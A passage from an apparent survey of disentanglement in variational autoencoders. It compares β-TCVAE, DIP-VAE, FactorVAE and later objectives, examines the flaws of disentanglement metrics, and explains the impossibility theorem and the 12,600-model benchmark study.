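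β-TCVAE needs no second network. It estimates q(z) from the batch, which is harder than it sounds. If z came from a particular image, that image's own Gaussian usually contributes most of the density at z, and a random batch would almost always leave that image out. Chen and colleagues therefore include it and reweight the sum. For a draw zᵢ from image i, in a batch of B images out of N,

ln q(zᵢ) ≈ ln [(1/NB) Σⱼ q(zᵢ|xⱼ)],

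where j runs over the batch. The same formula applied to single latents gives the remaining terms of T. On average the estimate falls below the true log density, a bias that Chen and colleagues accept because the method adds no settings to tune. Kim and Mnih had also tried estimating q(z) from a batch, but could not make it work.

DIP-VAE only needs covariances, which are easy to estimate from a batch. The covariance of the sampled latents is the average covariance of the encoder's noise plus the covariance of its means. Since a standard VAE encoder adds noise to each latent independently, any covariance between different latents comes from the means. Both versions of DIP-VAE push these covariances towards zero. They also push the diagonal entries of the covariance matrix they penalize towards 1, because otherwise training could reduce the covariances by shrinking the means.

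DIP-VAE-I and DIP-VAE-II treat spare latents differently. DIP-VAE-I requires the means of every latent to have variance 1, so every latent has to carry information. If there are more latents than factors, this can split one factor across several latents. In DIP-VAE-II, an unused latent can reach a variance of 1 through noise alone, so Kumar and colleagues recommend this version for data with few factors.

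Matching covariances is a weaker requirement than independence. If one latent is a standard Gaussian and another is its square, their covariance is zero although the first determines the second. For DIP-VAE-II on dSprites, Kumar and colleagues also penalised third-order moments, which would detect this case. Penalties on sampled latents have another limitation, because users of a trained model usually read the encoder's means instead of samples. *A Sober Look at the Unsupervised Learning of Disentangled Representations* later compared all six VAE variants and found that the means often stayed correlated.

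### What the papers reported against the β-VAE

Kumar and colleagues tested DIP-VAE on dSprites with the β-VAE separation score and their own score, SAP, which measures how much better the best latent predicts a factor than the second-best does. They used a penalty weight a of 10 for DIP-VAE-I, and 5 or 500 for DIP-VAE-II.

| Model on dSprites | β-VAE score | SAP | Reconstruction error per pixel |
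|---|---|---|---|
| Plain VAE | 81.3% | 0.04 | 0.0017 |
| β-VAE, β = 4 | 80.7% | 0.08 | 0.0032 |
| β-VAE, β = 60 | 95.7% | 0.55 | 0.0113 |
| DIP-VAE-I | 98.7% | 0.19 | 0.0018 |
| DIP-VAE-II, a = 5 | 95.3% | 0.22 | 0.0023 |
| DIP-VAE-II, a = 500 | 98.0% | 0.53 | 0.0079 |

DIP-VAE-I had the best β-VAE score and reconstructed almost as well as the plain VAE, but its latent traversals looked less well separated than those of the β-VAE with β = 60. That β-VAE had the highest SAP, even though its images were hazy blobs. DIP-VAE-II nearly matched its SAP with 30% less reconstruction error, but the error was still more than four times the plain VAE's. This weakens the claim by Kumar and colleagues that their method adds no conflict between separation and reconstruction. The claim is better supported on CelebA, a dataset of celebrity photographs, where DIP-VAE-I came close to the SAP of the best β-VAE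 (3.69 against 3.72, on a different scale from the earlier scores) with an error only 3% above the plain VAE's.

The table also shows that such scores carry over poorly between papers. Higgins and colleagues found that the β-VAE with β = 4 scored almost 38 points higher than the plain VAE on the same data and with the same type of score, but in this table both models score about 81%.

Kim and Mnih compared FactorVAE with the β-VAE over ten random starts per setting. They used a new measure, the FactorVAE score, which checks whether the latent that varies least identifies the factor held fixed. On dSprites, the best average score was about 0.82 for FactorVAE (γ = 40) and 0.73 for the β-VAE (β = 4), both with a reconstruction error of about 45. Neither method captured shape reliably.

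They also used 3D Shapes, a set of 480,000 images of an object in a room, with six factors: the object's shape, size and colour, the colours of the floor and wall, and the viewing angle. The two methods reached similar best average scores, and FactorVAE's error was only slightly lower (3,515 against 3,570). The best run of each method scored a perfect 1.00, but across many random starts both had trouble separating shape from size. FactorVAE's advantage was therefore smaller on 3D Shapes than on dSprites, where it was clear.

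Chen and colleagues measured disentanglement with the mutual information gap (MIG), which compares the two latents that carry the most information about each factor. On dSprites and synthetic 3D faces, β-TCVAE had the highest median MIG, close to the best score by any method, though about half of its runs could still score poorly. As β varied, lower total correlation was associated with higher MIG, more strongly for β-TCVAE than for the β-VAE. On images of chairs, β-TCVAE also captured chair material and the leg rotation of swivel chairs, which the β-VAE missed.

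In the same experiments, FactorVAE did worse than the β-VAE on dSprites, whereas Kim and Mnih had found that it did better. Chen and colleagues attribute this to their use of fully connected networks, where Kim and Mnih used convolutional ones. Since FactorVAE and β-TCVAE share an objective, the gap between them must come from the estimator and the training, which evidently matter as much as the choice of penalty.

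A more recent test supports β-TCVAE more than DIP-VAE. Saha, Joshi and Whitaker (2025), in *Disentanglement Analysis in Deep Latent Variable Models Matching Aggregate Posterior Distributions*, trained each model from ten random starts with six latents, mostly using settings recommended in earlier papers. They left out the FactorVAE model because its discriminator is hard to train. The table shows the average FactorVAE score in percent, followed by the reconstruction error.

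| Model | dSprites | 3D Shapes |
|---|---|---|
| Plain VAE | 64.8 / 3.7 | 56.2 / 10.5 |
| β-TCVAE | 75.6 / 6.4 | 75.5 / 11.5 |
| DIP-VAE-I | 61.8 / 3.6 | 51.9 / 10.2 |
| DIP-VAE-II | 60.7 / 3.5 | 63.7 / 12.1 |

β-TCVAE led on both data sets, but its error on dSprites was over 70% higher than the plain VAE's. DIP-VAE-I scored slightly below the plain VAE on both. Most of these averages hide large differences between runs: on 3D Shapes, the standard deviation of the β-TCVAE score was 12.8 points.

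### Independent latents and true factors

All of these penalties assume that the true factors vary independently in the data. Kim and Mnih acknowledge this and note that the assumption suits synthetic data better than most realistic data. In photographs of faces, for example, beards are rare among women. Kumar and colleagues note that a dataset may also contain accidental dependence, such as more smiling men than smiling women.

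When factors are dependent, the penalty can favour latents that mix them over latents that separate them. Suppose age and greyness of hair, both measured in standard deviations from the average, have a joint Gaussian distribution with correlation 0.8. A model with one latent for each factor has a total correlation of 0.51 nats. Another model could use the sum and the difference of the two factors, each rescaled to variance 1. These mixtures are independent, carry the same information and allow the same reconstructions. The model that uses them already scores 0.51 nats higher on the plain VAE objective, and it scores about 21 nats higher on the FactorVAE objective with γ = 40.

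Weaker dependence between factors in the data may do less harm. Chen and colleagues varied only the two pose angles of their synthetic faces and made some combinations up to four times as likely as others. β-TCVAE could still separate the angles, more often than the β-VAE did, though less often than with evenly sampled data.

Even if the factors are independent, low total correlation does not guarantee that the latents match them. Kim and Mnih call it "necessary but not sufficient". If the encoder ignores the image and always returns the prior, total correlation is zero but the latents are useless, so they compare methods at equal reconstruction error. This comparison does not rule out the rotated face model, which reconstructs perfectly from mixed latents. Total correlation is zero both before and after the rotation, so penalising it more heavily cannot favour the original axes.

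Saha and colleagues give a practical example, the AVAE, an autoencoder trained so that its aggregate posterior closely matches a standard Gaussian. On 3D Shapes, its MIG was only 0.08 when they scored each latent separately. When they used the known factors to find the direction in latent space that best followed each one, the MIG along these directions was 0.67. The AVAE had largely separated the factors, but not along its latent axes. For β-TCVAE, the same procedure raised the MIG only from 0.40 to 0.46. Following Rolínek and colleagues, Saha and colleagues attribute the better alignment of VAEs to the encoder's diagonal covariance, which is already part of the plain VAE, rather than to the added penalties.

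### Later objectives: Relevance Factor VAE and bfVAE

Kim, Wang and colleagues (2019), in *Relevance Factor VAE*, objected that FactorVAE and its relatives penalise all latents alike, whether or not they are useful. Their model learns a relevance weight between 0 and 1 for each latent. It relaxes the KL penalty on relevant latents, tightens it on the others, and concentrates the total correlation penalty on the relevant ones. They reason partly that a relevant latent should be far from Gaussian across the data set. This is not always true, since both latents in the example with correlation 0.8 are informative and exactly Gaussian. They still report better separation than earlier methods on several benchmarks.

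A recent framework, bfVAE, combines total correlation with the target capacity C of Burgess and colleagues. Lang, Rahman and Liu (2026), in *A Unified Latent Space Disentanglement VAE Framework with Robust Disentanglement Effectiveness Evaluation*, train it to minimise

reconstruction loss + β |KL term − C| + γT.

This objective reduces to the β-VAE when C = 0 and γ = 0, to FactorVAE when C = 0 and β = 1, and to the plain VAE when C = 0, β = 1 and γ = 0. DIP-VAE is not a special case of it. Lang and colleagues expect a larger C to help with tables of measurements, which usually contain less redundancy than images and so lose more when the KL term compresses them.

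They compared bfVAE with the plain VAE, the β-VAE, FactorVAE and both versions of DIP-VAE on seven data sets. Two were synthetic tables with known factors (FA15 and FA100), three were real tables of wine measurements, football statistics and gene activity, and two were image sets, MNIST (handwritten digits) and CelebA. They trained each model ten times, or five times on CelebA. They also introduced an index called LSSI, because most of these data sets have no known factors. LSSI runs from 0 to 1 and is high when different latents affect different input features. The table gives LSSI, calculated by varying one latent at a time, followed by the reconstruction error.

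| Model | FA15 | FA100 | MNIST | CelebA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| bfVAE | 0.89 / 0.75 | 0.91 / 0.39 | 0.18 / 3.10 | 0.12 / 11.07 |
| FactorVAE | 0.81 / 2.13 | 0.94 / 1.28 | 0.09 / 3.46 | 0.05 / 10.36 |
| β-VAE | 0.37 / 0.64 | 0.25 / 0.56 | 0.05 / 5.11 | 0.00 / 19.58 |
| Plain VAE | 0.54 / 2.18 | 0.87 / 1.35 | 0.08 / 3.28 | 0.03 / 10.16 |
| DIP-VAE-I | 0.63 / 1.70 | 0.87 / 1.49 | 0.09 / 3.30 | 0.03 / 10.21 |
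| DIP-VAE-II | 0.50 / 2.36 | 0.93 / 1.38 | 0.10 / 3.33 | 0.03 / 10.21 |

Lang and colleagues conclude that bfVAE offers the best overall trade-off, and on most of these data sets it combines a high index with a low error. However, the β-VAE reconstructed the FA15, wine and football data better, and on CelebA every model except the β-VAE had a lower error than bfVAE. bfVAE should also have some advantage because it has three settings to tune and includes three of the five models it was compared with as special cases.

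The index favours data like the synthetic tables, because a score of 1 requires each latent to affect its own set of features. In dSprites, however, horizontal and vertical position change the same pixels, so even a model that separated them perfectly would score low. The scores that use known factors distinguished less clearly between models. On FA100, bfVAE, FactorVAE and both versions of DIP-VAE all achieved a perfect average on the β-VAE score and the FactorVAE score.

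## 2017 to 2026: how separation is scored

Researchers judge whether one VAE separates factors better than another using scores that compare each model's latents with the true factors. These scores require data whose factors are known. Most such data comes from rendering one image for every combination of factor values.

### Benchmark data with known factors

Seven image sets recur in the literature. In the table, the number after a factor is how many values that factor can take. *Disentanglement via Latent Quantization* (Hsu, Dorrell and colleagues, 2023) lists these counts for Shapes3D (also called 3D Shapes), MPI3D, Falcor3D and Isaac3D.

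| Data set | What the images show | Factors |
|---|---|---|
| dSprites | A white shape on black | 5: shape (3), size (6), rotation (40), horizontal and vertical position (32 each) |
| Shapes3D | An object in a plain room | 6: object shape (4), object size (8), camera angle and the colours of object, floor and wall (10 or 15 each) |
| Cars3D | Rendered cars | 3: car model, camera elevation, azimuth |
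| SmallNORB | Photographs of toys | 4: toy category, camera elevation, azimuth, lighting |
| MPI3D | A real robot arm holding an object | 7: object colour (4), shape (4) and size (2), camera height (3), background colour (3), two arm positions (40 each) |
| Falcor3D | One scene under changing light and viewpoint | 7: light intensity (5), light position in three dimensions (6 each), camera position in three dimensions (6 each) |
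| Isaac3D | A simulated robot arm holding an object | 9: object shape (3), size (4) and colour (4), two arm positions (8 and 5), camera height (4), light intensity (4) and direction (6), wall colour (4) |

Multiplying the counts gives the size of the data set. The MPI3D version in the table, for example, has 4 × 4 × 2 × 3 × 3 × 40 × 40 = 460,800 images. Every combination appears exactly once, so the factors are independent, as the penalties on total correlation assume. *Challenging Common Assumptions in the Unsupervised Learning of Disentangled Representations* (2018) reimplemented most of the scores below and lists its reliance on a few independent, discrete factors among its limitations.

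### What the scores reward

Separation has several meanings, and each score measures only some of them. The grouping below extends the one used for the older scores in *Are Disentangled Representations Helpful for Abstract Visual Reasoning?* (2019).

| What earns a high score | Usual name | Scores |
|---|---|---|
| Each latent carries at most one factor | Modularity | β-VAE score, FactorVAE score, DCI disentanglement, Modularity, InfoM |
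| Each factor sits in one latent | Compactness | MIG, SAP, DCI completeness, InfoC |
| The latents together predict the factors | Explicitness | DCI informativeness, R², InfoE |
| Latents and factors pair off one to one | (none) | MCC |

Anyone who wants to read a single latent needs modularity. Compactness matters less, because if two latents both follow only hair length, you can read either one. Hsu and colleagues rank modularity first for similar reasons, and the metrics review *Measuring Disentanglement* (2020) also ranks it above compactness for practical uses.

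### One factor per latent

The β-VAE score, which Higgins and colleagues introduced along with their model, is the accuracy of a linear classifier that predicts which factor pairs of images share. To make each example for the classifier, a program picks a factor at random and draws pairs of images that share its value but differ at random in everything else. It then averages the absolute difference between the two images' latents over all the pairs, which gives one number per latent. A latent that follows only the shared factor hardly differs within a pair, so its number is close to zero. *Challenging Common Assumptions* used 64 pairs per example, with 10,000 examples to train the classifier and 5,000 to test it.

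This classifier can identify a factor by elimination. If a model separates all the factors except one, and no latent's number is close to zero, the shared factor must be the one the model did not separate. *Disentangled Representation Learning* (2022), a survey, notes that a model can therefore score 100% after separating only K − 1 of K factors.

Kim and Mnih designed the FactorVAE score to fix several weaknesses of the β-VAE score. It uses batches of images that share the value of one factor. For each batch, the method finds the latent whose variance within the batch is smallest relative to its variance over the whole data set. It then assigns each latent the factor that was most often fixed when that latent varied least. The score is the fraction of new batches in which these assignments correctly identify the fixed factor.

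DCI disentanglement, Modularity, MIG and SAP each build a table with one entry for every pair of latent and factor, then condense it into one number, as *A Sober Look at the Unsupervised Learning of Disentangled Representations* points out.

For DCI (disentanglement, completeness and informativeness), which Eastwood and Williams proposed in 2018, the entries come from predictors. A researcher trains one predictor per factor, often a set of decision trees, with all the latents as input, and records how important latent i was for predicting factor k. Dividing each latent's importances by their sum gives shares pᵢₖ. The disentanglement of latent i, and of the whole model, is then

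Dᵢ = 1 + (Σₖ pᵢₖ ln pᵢₖ) / ln K and D = Σᵢ wᵢDᵢ,

where wᵢ is latent i's share of all the importance in the table. Dᵢ is 1 if the latent matters for a single factor and 0 if it matters equally for all K.

Modularity, from Ridgeway and Mozer (2018), uses mutual information instead. Let mᵢₖ be the information latent i carries about factor k, and let t be the factor it carries most about. The latent's score is

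1 − (Σ mᵢₖ² over all factors except t) / ((K − 1) mᵢₜ²),

and the model's score is the plain average over latents.

InfoM is the modularity part of InfoMEC, a set of three scores from Hsu and colleagues. It divides each mutual information by the factor's entropy, so that every entry lies between 0 and 1. For each latent it takes the largest entry as a share of the sum of that latent's entries, averages these shares over the latents in use, and rescales:

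InfoM = (average share − 1/K) / (1 − 1/K).

The rescaling makes the score 0 when every latent carries equal information about all the factors.

### One latent per factor, and information kept

The mutual information gap (MIG) of Chen and colleagues compares each factor's two most informative latents. With H for the factor's entropy,

MIG = average over factors of (largest information − second largest) / H.

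SAP, from Kumar and colleagues, measures the same kind of gap, but between scores for how well single latents predict a factor. It uses linear regression for continuous factors and a classifier for discrete ones. DCI completeness uses the same calculation as DCI disentanglement, and InfoC the same as InfoM, with latents and factors swapped.

The mean correlation coefficient (MCC) is the usual score in work on identifiability. It pairs each factor with a different latent, chooses the pairing that gives the highest total correlation, and averages:

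MCC = (1/K) × maximum over pairings of Σ |correlation of factor k with its latent|.

Scoring with Pearson correlation gives the highest score to latents that are linear functions of their factors. Scoring with rank correlation also gives the maximum score when the relationship is curved, as long as the curve always rises or always falls.

Explicitness scores use all the latents at once. DCI informativeness is the accuracy of the predictors DCI has already trained. R² is the share of a factor's variance that a regression on the latents explains. InfoE is the fraction by which a linear model of the latents reduces the uncertainty about a factor, and for continuous factors it equals R². The rotated face model would have a perfect R², because each factor is a weighted sum of its latents.

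### A gap and a modularity score by hand

Suppose that face images vary in two independent ways. Hair is short or long, lighting is dim or bright, and all four combinations are equally common, so each factor has an entropy of 1 bit. An invented model with three latents carries this much information about them, in bits:

| Latent | Hair length | Lighting |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.9 | 0.9 |
| 2 | 0.1 | 0.1 |
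| 3 | 0.2 | 0 |

Latent 1 can carry nearly all the information about both factors by taking four values, one for each combination.

For hair length, the gap between the best two latents is 0.9 − 0.2 = 0.7. For lighting, it is 0.9 − 0.1 = 0.8. The MIG is the average of these two gaps, 0.75, which is far above the 0.40 that β-TCVAE reached on 3D Shapes in the tests by Saha and colleagues.

For InfoM, the largest shares are 0.9/1.8 = 0.5 for latent 1, 0.1/0.2 = 0.5 for latent 2 and 0.2/0.2 = 1 for latent 3. Their average is 0.67, so InfoM = (0.67 − 0.5)/(1 − 0.5) = 0.33. The Modularity formula gives the three latents 0, 0 and 1, which also averages 0.33. Even 0.33 is too high, because it comes entirely from latent 3, which carries little information. Weighting the latents as DCI does would give latent 3 only 0.2/2.2 of the total weight and lower the score to 0.09.

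The disagreement can also go the other way. If latents 1 and 2 each carried 0.9 bits about hair length and none about lighting, and latent 3 carried 0.9 bits about lighting alone, the MIG would be only (0 + 0.9)/2 = 0.45, while both modularity scores would be 1. MIG ranks this second model lower, even though it is easier to interpret because each latent has one meaning.

A model with more active latents than factors cannot be both perfectly modular and perfectly compact. If every active latent carries exactly one factor (modularity), some factor must occupy more than one latent, which reduces compactness. Baykal, Kandemir and Unal (2024), in *Disentanglement with Factor Quantized Variational Autoencoders*, follow the common practice of using twice as many latents as factors, so they prioritize modularity.

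### High scores for mixtures, low scores for separate latents

In *How to Not Measure Disentanglement*, Sepliarskaia, Kiseleva and de Rijke (2019) tested whether each of five scores is high for every representation that has the property it is meant to measure, and low for every representation that lacks it. They found counterexamples for four.

In one of them, each of three latents copies one of two factors, chosen at random for every image. All the latents are mixed, but the β-VAE score is 99.7%. Each shared factor makes a different pair of latents differ less, and the classifier needs only that pattern. In another, three latents are weighted sums of three Gaussian factors:

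- latent 1 = 0.5a + 0.4b + 0.5c
- latent 2 = 0.4a + 0.5b + 0.5c
- latent 3 = 0.4a + 0.4b + 0.6c

The FactorVAE score is a perfect 1. Fixing a removes 38% of the variance of latent 1 and about 24% of the variance of the other two latents, so latent 1 reliably varies least. The score depends only on which latent varies least, so it doesn't reflect that most of latent 1's variation still comes from b and c.

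SAP can also give a low score to a representation that separates the factors perfectly. If two factors are uniform between −1 and 1 and each latent is the fifteenth power of one of them, the SAP score is only 0.32, because a straight line fits the relationship between latent and factor badly. DCI disentanglement met neither requirement. With eleven factors, it gave only 0.6 to latents that each had 80% of their importance on one factor and 2% on each of the others. With two factors, it gave 0.957 to a model in which one good latent outweighed another that carried almost no information.

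MIG met both requirements, but only as a measure of compactness. As the worked example shows, it can be high even for a latent that mixes everything. Sepliarskaia and colleagues therefore proposed 3CharM. For each latent, this score subtracts the information about the second-best factor from that about the best, then gives each factor the score of its best dedicated latent. In the worked example, 3CharM would be 0.1.

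Their last example has two clean latents, one per factor, and a third that mixes both factors. If the clean latents carry 0.9 bits each and the mixed one carries 0.8 bits about each factor, their formulas give a MIG of 0.1, a DCI disentanglement of 0.53 and a 3CharM of 0.9, while the β-VAE and FactorVAE scores are both 1. The right score depends on the purpose. An auditor who can tell which latents are clean has everything needed, but one who picks a latent at random might get the mixed one.

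Metrics also differ in how they score rotation, the failure that most concerns an auditor. *Enriching Disentanglement* (2023) applied existing metrics to constructed representations, including a rotated one and a random one.

| Representation | β-VAE score | FactorVAE score | MIG | DCI disentanglement | DCI informativeness |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rotated | 0.96 | 0.34 | 0.17 | 0.40 | 1.00 |
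| Random | 0.34 | 0.33 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.04 |

The β-VAE score hardly changes under the rotation, and the FactorVAE score is about the same for the rotated latents as for noise. Only the last two columns together show that the rotated representation keeps all the information but mixes it across latents. A high β-VAE score, such as the 99.2% that Higgins and colleagues reported on dSprites, is therefore weak evidence that each latent follows a single factor. Their plots of each latent against the factors are better evidence.

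### Settings hidden inside a score

DCI also depends on its predictor. Hsu and colleagues computed it for three models using forests of 100 decision trees and varied the trees' maximum depth. Disentanglement and completeness changed greatly with depth, and both were easy to overestimate. Researchers can address this by choosing the depth that best predicts the factors on held-out data before looking at either score, but Hsu and colleagues note that some earlier work skipped this step. *Measuring Disentanglement* found predictor-based scores to be the best family, but only if researchers set their parameters carefully.

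Scores based on mutual information have a similar weakness. Latents are continuous, so researchers often estimate their information by sorting the values into bins. *Challenging Common Assumptions* used 20 bins. Hsu and colleagues found that the choice of bins changed InfoM and InfoC drastically. They instead use an estimator based on the distances between neighbouring data points, and its results barely changed when they varied its one setting. In their experiments, InfoM and DCI disentanglement ranked models similarly (rank correlation 0.80), but the two compactness scores agreed less (0.59).

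Two papers may also use the same metric name for different calculations. Chen and colleagues computed MIG from sampled latents, whereas *Challenging Common Assumptions* used the encoder's means. That paper also treated every factor as discrete, which changed SAP and DCI from regression to classification.

### Hidden assumptions: the study by Joshi and colleagues

Joshi, Saulus and colleagues (2026), in *Who Guards the Guardians?*, argue that such failures are predictable. Each score relies on assumptions about the factors and the encoder, and if an assumption is false, the score can be wrong however much data there is. To isolate this effect, they drew factors from known distributions, transformed them into latents by formula, and scored the result, without training any models.

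The taxonomy has two axes. One is how the factors relate to each other, and its example is the temperature, resistance, current and voltage of an electric circuit.

| Relation between factors | Example |
|---|---|
| Independent | Outside causes set temperature and current separately |
| Correlated | A thermostat makes temperature and current vary together |
| One factor fixes another | Temperature determines resistance |
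| Several factors jointly fix another | Current and resistance determine voltage |

The four quantities in the circuit have only two degrees of freedom, so a model with two latents could represent them without losing anything.

The other axis is the form of the latents. With as many latents as factors, each latent may be a rescaled factor, a curved function of one factor, or a linear mixture of several. With fewer latents, some factors are missing. With more, the latents may contain copies, mixtures, or factors spread over several latents, so that no single latent is enough to recover the factor. Pure noise serves as a control.

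Their worked failure concerns MCC and correlated factors. Take head angle, age and greyness of hair, each with a standard deviation of 1, and let age and greyness have correlation ρ. A model recovers the angle perfectly but mixes the other two:

latent 2 = age + 0.9 × greyness and latent 3 = 0.9 × age + greyness.

In general, with a mixing weight ε in place of 0.9, each of these latents correlates with its own factor at

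r = (1 + ερ) / √(1 + ε² + 2ερ),

and MCC = (1 + 2r)/3. For ε = 0.9 and independent factors, r is 0.74 and MCC is 0.83. At ρ = 0.8, r rises to 0.95 and MCC to 0.97. At ρ = 0.99, MCC exceeds 0.99. The encoder is the same in all three cases, and both latents are almost equal mixtures. Only the data have changed. Even the 0.83 for independent factors could pass for good recovery.

This matters because identifiability research relies heavily on MCC. Joshi and colleagues found that, of 62 conference papers on nonlinear ICA and causal representation learning from 2020 to 2025, 25 used MCC, 9 used R² and 2 used DCI. Many of the theorems in this field allow correlated factors, so a score inflated by correlation can make a trained model appear to meet a theorem's guarantee when it does not.

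R², which stays the same as correlation changes, has been recommended for correlated factors. But it does not distinguish linear mixtures from separate factors, so it can only support the claim that the factors were recovered up to a linear map. DCI disentanglement does penalise mixtures, but it dropped almost to zero under moderate mixing and no longer distinguished a usable representation from a useless one.

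The scores were also misleading when the number of latents differed from the number of factors. MCC was still 1.0 when a representation kept only one of ten factors, because it counts only factors matched to a latent. For linear mixtures, DCI disentanglement rose from about 0.42 with 1.5 latents per factor to about 0.80 with ten, although the factors were no less mixed. MCC fell from about 0.85 when each factor was spread over two latents to about 0.65 when it was spread over ten, although those latents together still determined the factor.

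Small samples can make noise look informative. With half as many latents as samples, MCC averaged 0.83 for random numbers. Joshi and colleagues conclude that MCC is unreliable once the number of latents m exceeds a tenth of the number of samples n. Their approximation for the score of noise, √(2 ln m / n), depends much more on n than on m, which suggests a more lenient rule for large samples. For 4,096 latents and 400 samples it gives about 0.20, which is too high to ignore but far below 0.83. They also recommend scoring a random representation of the same size on the same number of samples and reporting both results, which requires no cutoff.

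The study used constructed latents, so it shows what can go wrong with a score, but not how often these errors occur with trained models. It also left out discrete factors and encoders that output distributions, both of which are present when a VAE is trained on dSprites.

### Scores without the true factors

All of these scores require the true factors. *Enforcing and Discovering Structure in Machine Learning* (2021) notes that computing them requires either control over the process that generated the data or a large set of examples labelled with factor values. The β-VAE and FactorVAE scores require control because they compare images in which one factor stays fixed, so *Robust Disentanglement of a Few Factors at a Time* (2020) left both out. The other scores need only labelled examples.

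An auditor of a model trained on real photographs or text usually has neither, and often lacks a complete list of the factors. Labels for a few suspected factors help only in part. Labels for hair length, for example, let an auditor find out which latents carry information about it. To find out whether one of those latents carries anything else, the auditor would need its entries for all the other factors, including those nobody has thought to label. In the worked example, an auditor with labels for hair length alone would calculate a gap of 0.7 and might name latent 1 "hair length", with no sign that it carries just as much information about lighting.

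## 2018 to 2020: the impossibility theorem and the test of 12,000 models

Higgins and colleagues and their successors designed their VAEs for unlabelled data, but researchers needed labels to score them, so nobody knew whether a VAE would separate the factors in a data set without labels. *Challenging Common Assumptions in the Unsupervised Learning of Disentangled Representations*, by Francesco Locatello and six co-authors, presents a theorem showing that unlabelled data alone cannot guarantee separation. It also reports an experiment with more than 12,000 models, which tested how well six popular methods separate the factors in practice and whether anyone could identify the successful models without labels.

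### The theorem and its proof

Take two or more independent latents z, with joint density p(z) = ∏ p(zᵢ). According to the theorem, there are infinitely many invertible functions f, from the range of z onto itself, with these properties:

- f(z) has exactly the same distribution as z.
- Every entry of f(z) depends on every entry of z. Formally, ∂fᵢ/∂zⱼ ≠ 0 for all i and j, except on a set of probability zero.

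The proof constructs f by transforming the latents to Gaussians, rotating them, and transforming them back. Gresele and colleagues describe the same steps for nonlinear ICA, but here the rotation is chosen to mix every latent.

1. Replace each latent by its percentile rank, uᵢ = P(Zᵢ ≤ zᵢ). The ranks are independent and uniform between 0 and 1.
2. Turn each rank into a standard Gaussian value, nᵢ = Φ⁻¹(uᵢ), where Φ is the cumulative distribution function of the standard Gaussian.
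3. Multiply the list n by an orthogonal matrix A that has no zero entries. Orthogonal matrices rotate or reflect without changing lengths, so the entries of An are again independent standard Gaussians.
4. Reverse the first two steps. Apply Φ to each entry, then the inverse of the corresponding latent's own distribution function.

Only step 3 combines different latents. The other steps stretch or squeeze one latent at a time without reversing the order of its values. By the chain rule, ∂fᵢ/∂zⱼ is therefore Aᵢⱼ times nonzero numbers, and since Aᵢⱼ is also nonzero, so is the derivative.

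One set of suitable matrices has the form A = I − 2vvᵀ, where v is a vector of length 1 with v₁² = α, for any α between 0 and ½, and the rest of its squared length is spread equally over the other entries. Each such A is orthogonal and has no zeros. Each α gives a different matrix, which produces the infinite family. With three latents and α = 1/3, each new Gaussian is one third of one old Gaussian minus two thirds of each of the other two.

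### Two latents under a 45-degree rotation

If the latents are already standard Gaussians, the steps before and after the rotation cancel, and f is just the rotation. For two latents and an angle of 45 degrees,

w₁ = (z₁ − z₂)/√2 and w₂ = (z₁ + z₂)/√2.

Each new latent has variance ½ + ½ = 1, and their covariance is ½ − ½ = 0. The new latents are jointly Gaussian, so zero covariance makes them independent, and the pair (w₁, w₂) has the same distribution as (z₁, z₂). But if z₁ is head angle and z₂ is skin brightness, turning the head by one standard deviation changes both new latents by 0.71.

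The conversion to Gaussian values is necessary for uniform latents because rotating them directly would turn their square into the easily detected diamond of the linear ICA example. The theorem's function keeps the square. For example, the point (0.9, 0.5) has Gaussian values of 1.28 and 0, which the rotation turns into 0.91 and 0.91, and converting back gives (0.82, 0.82). If the second latent rises from 0.5 to 0.8 while the first stays at 0.9, the result moves to (0.62, 0.93). Changing one old latent therefore changes both new ones, but the new latents still fill the square as evenly as before over the whole data set.

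Linear ICA avoids this problem by allowing only linear mixing, which excludes such a function. A VAE's decoder is a flexible neural network, so it can undo f before producing the image.

### A guarantee from data alone, and what remains possible

Suppose a method has found a representation that separates z perfectly. A second model, with latents f(z) and a decoder that first undoes f, could have generated the same data. Both models give every image the same probability. The representation separates the latents of the first model but thoroughly mixes those of the second. Because the method uses only images, it cannot determine which model is the true one.

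Even an unlimited number of unlabelled images does not make it easier to choose between z and f(z). In *A Commentary on the Unsupervised Learning of Disentangled Representations*, Locatello, Bauer and colleagues (2020) contrast this with supervised learning, where even a simple nearest-neighbour classifier approaches the best possible accuracy as labelled examples accumulate.

However, the theorem covers arbitrary generative models, and the processes behind real data may have more structure. It also doesn't establish how often a particular training procedure learns z rather than f(z). A method can succeed through inductive bias, but only if the bias favors some solutions over others and the favored solutions match the true factors of the data. A bias that works on dSprites may fail on photographs, and researchers could not detect the failure from the photographs alone.

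*Challenging Common Assumptions* calls the result perhaps unsurprising, given what Hyvärinen and Pajunen had proved about nonlinear ICA. The paper adds an explicit construction of two models in which every latent of one depends on every latent of the other. The theorem covers only independent latents, though Locatello and his co-authors expect a similar result for dependent ones. It does not apply when the factors are observed for some of the images.

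### 12,600 models with one architecture

To test whether the biases of existing methods are good enough, the team trained six VAE variants on seven data sets, with six penalty strengths per variant and 50 random seeds per setting. A seed fixes the random choices in a training run, including the network's starting weights. Training all 12,600 models took the equivalent of about two and a half years on one graphics processor.

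| Method | Setting varied | Values |
|---|---|---|
| β-VAE | β | 1, 2, 4, 6, 8, 16 |
| AnnealedVAE | Final capacity C, in nats | 5, 10, 25, 50, 75, 100 |
| FactorVAE | γ | 10, 20, 30, 40, 50, 100 |
| β-TCVAE | β | 1, 2, 4, 6, 8, 10 |
| DIP-VAE-I | a, with b = 10a | 1, 2, 5, 10, 20, 50 |
| DIP-VAE-II | a, with b = a | 1, 2, 5, 10, 20, 50 |

All models used the same convolutional network with ten latents, the same optimiser, batches of 64 images and 300,000 training steps. Earlier papers had each used their own networks, so their comparisons mixed the effects of the objective and the architecture. The team fixed the settings in advance and used labels only for scoring.

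The data sets were dSprites, Shapes3D, Cars3D, SmallNORB and three new versions of dSprites. Color-dSprites gives the shape a random colour, Noisy-dSprites fills the background with random noise, and Scream-dSprites puts a random patch of Edvard Munch's painting *The Scream* behind the shape. Each model received six scores: the β-VAE score, the FactorVAE score, MIG, SAP, DCI disentanglement and Modularity.

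The plain VAE appears twice in the table, as β-VAE with β = 1 and as β-TCVAE with β = 1. FactorVAE and β-TCVAE have the same objective when γ = β − 1, so the β-TCVAE values correspond to γ between 0 and 9, while the FactorVAE values start at 10. Any difference between their results may therefore come from the strength of the penalty as well as from how each method estimates it.

### Objective, strength and seed

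A regression that predicted the scores from the objective alone explained 37% of their variance, averaged over data sets and scores. Adding the penalty strength as a predictor raised this to 59%. *Challenging Common Assumptions* attributes the remaining variance to the seed, which a user cannot usefully control. On Cars3D, for example, a run with a good seed and a poor setting often scored higher than one with a bad seed and a good setting.

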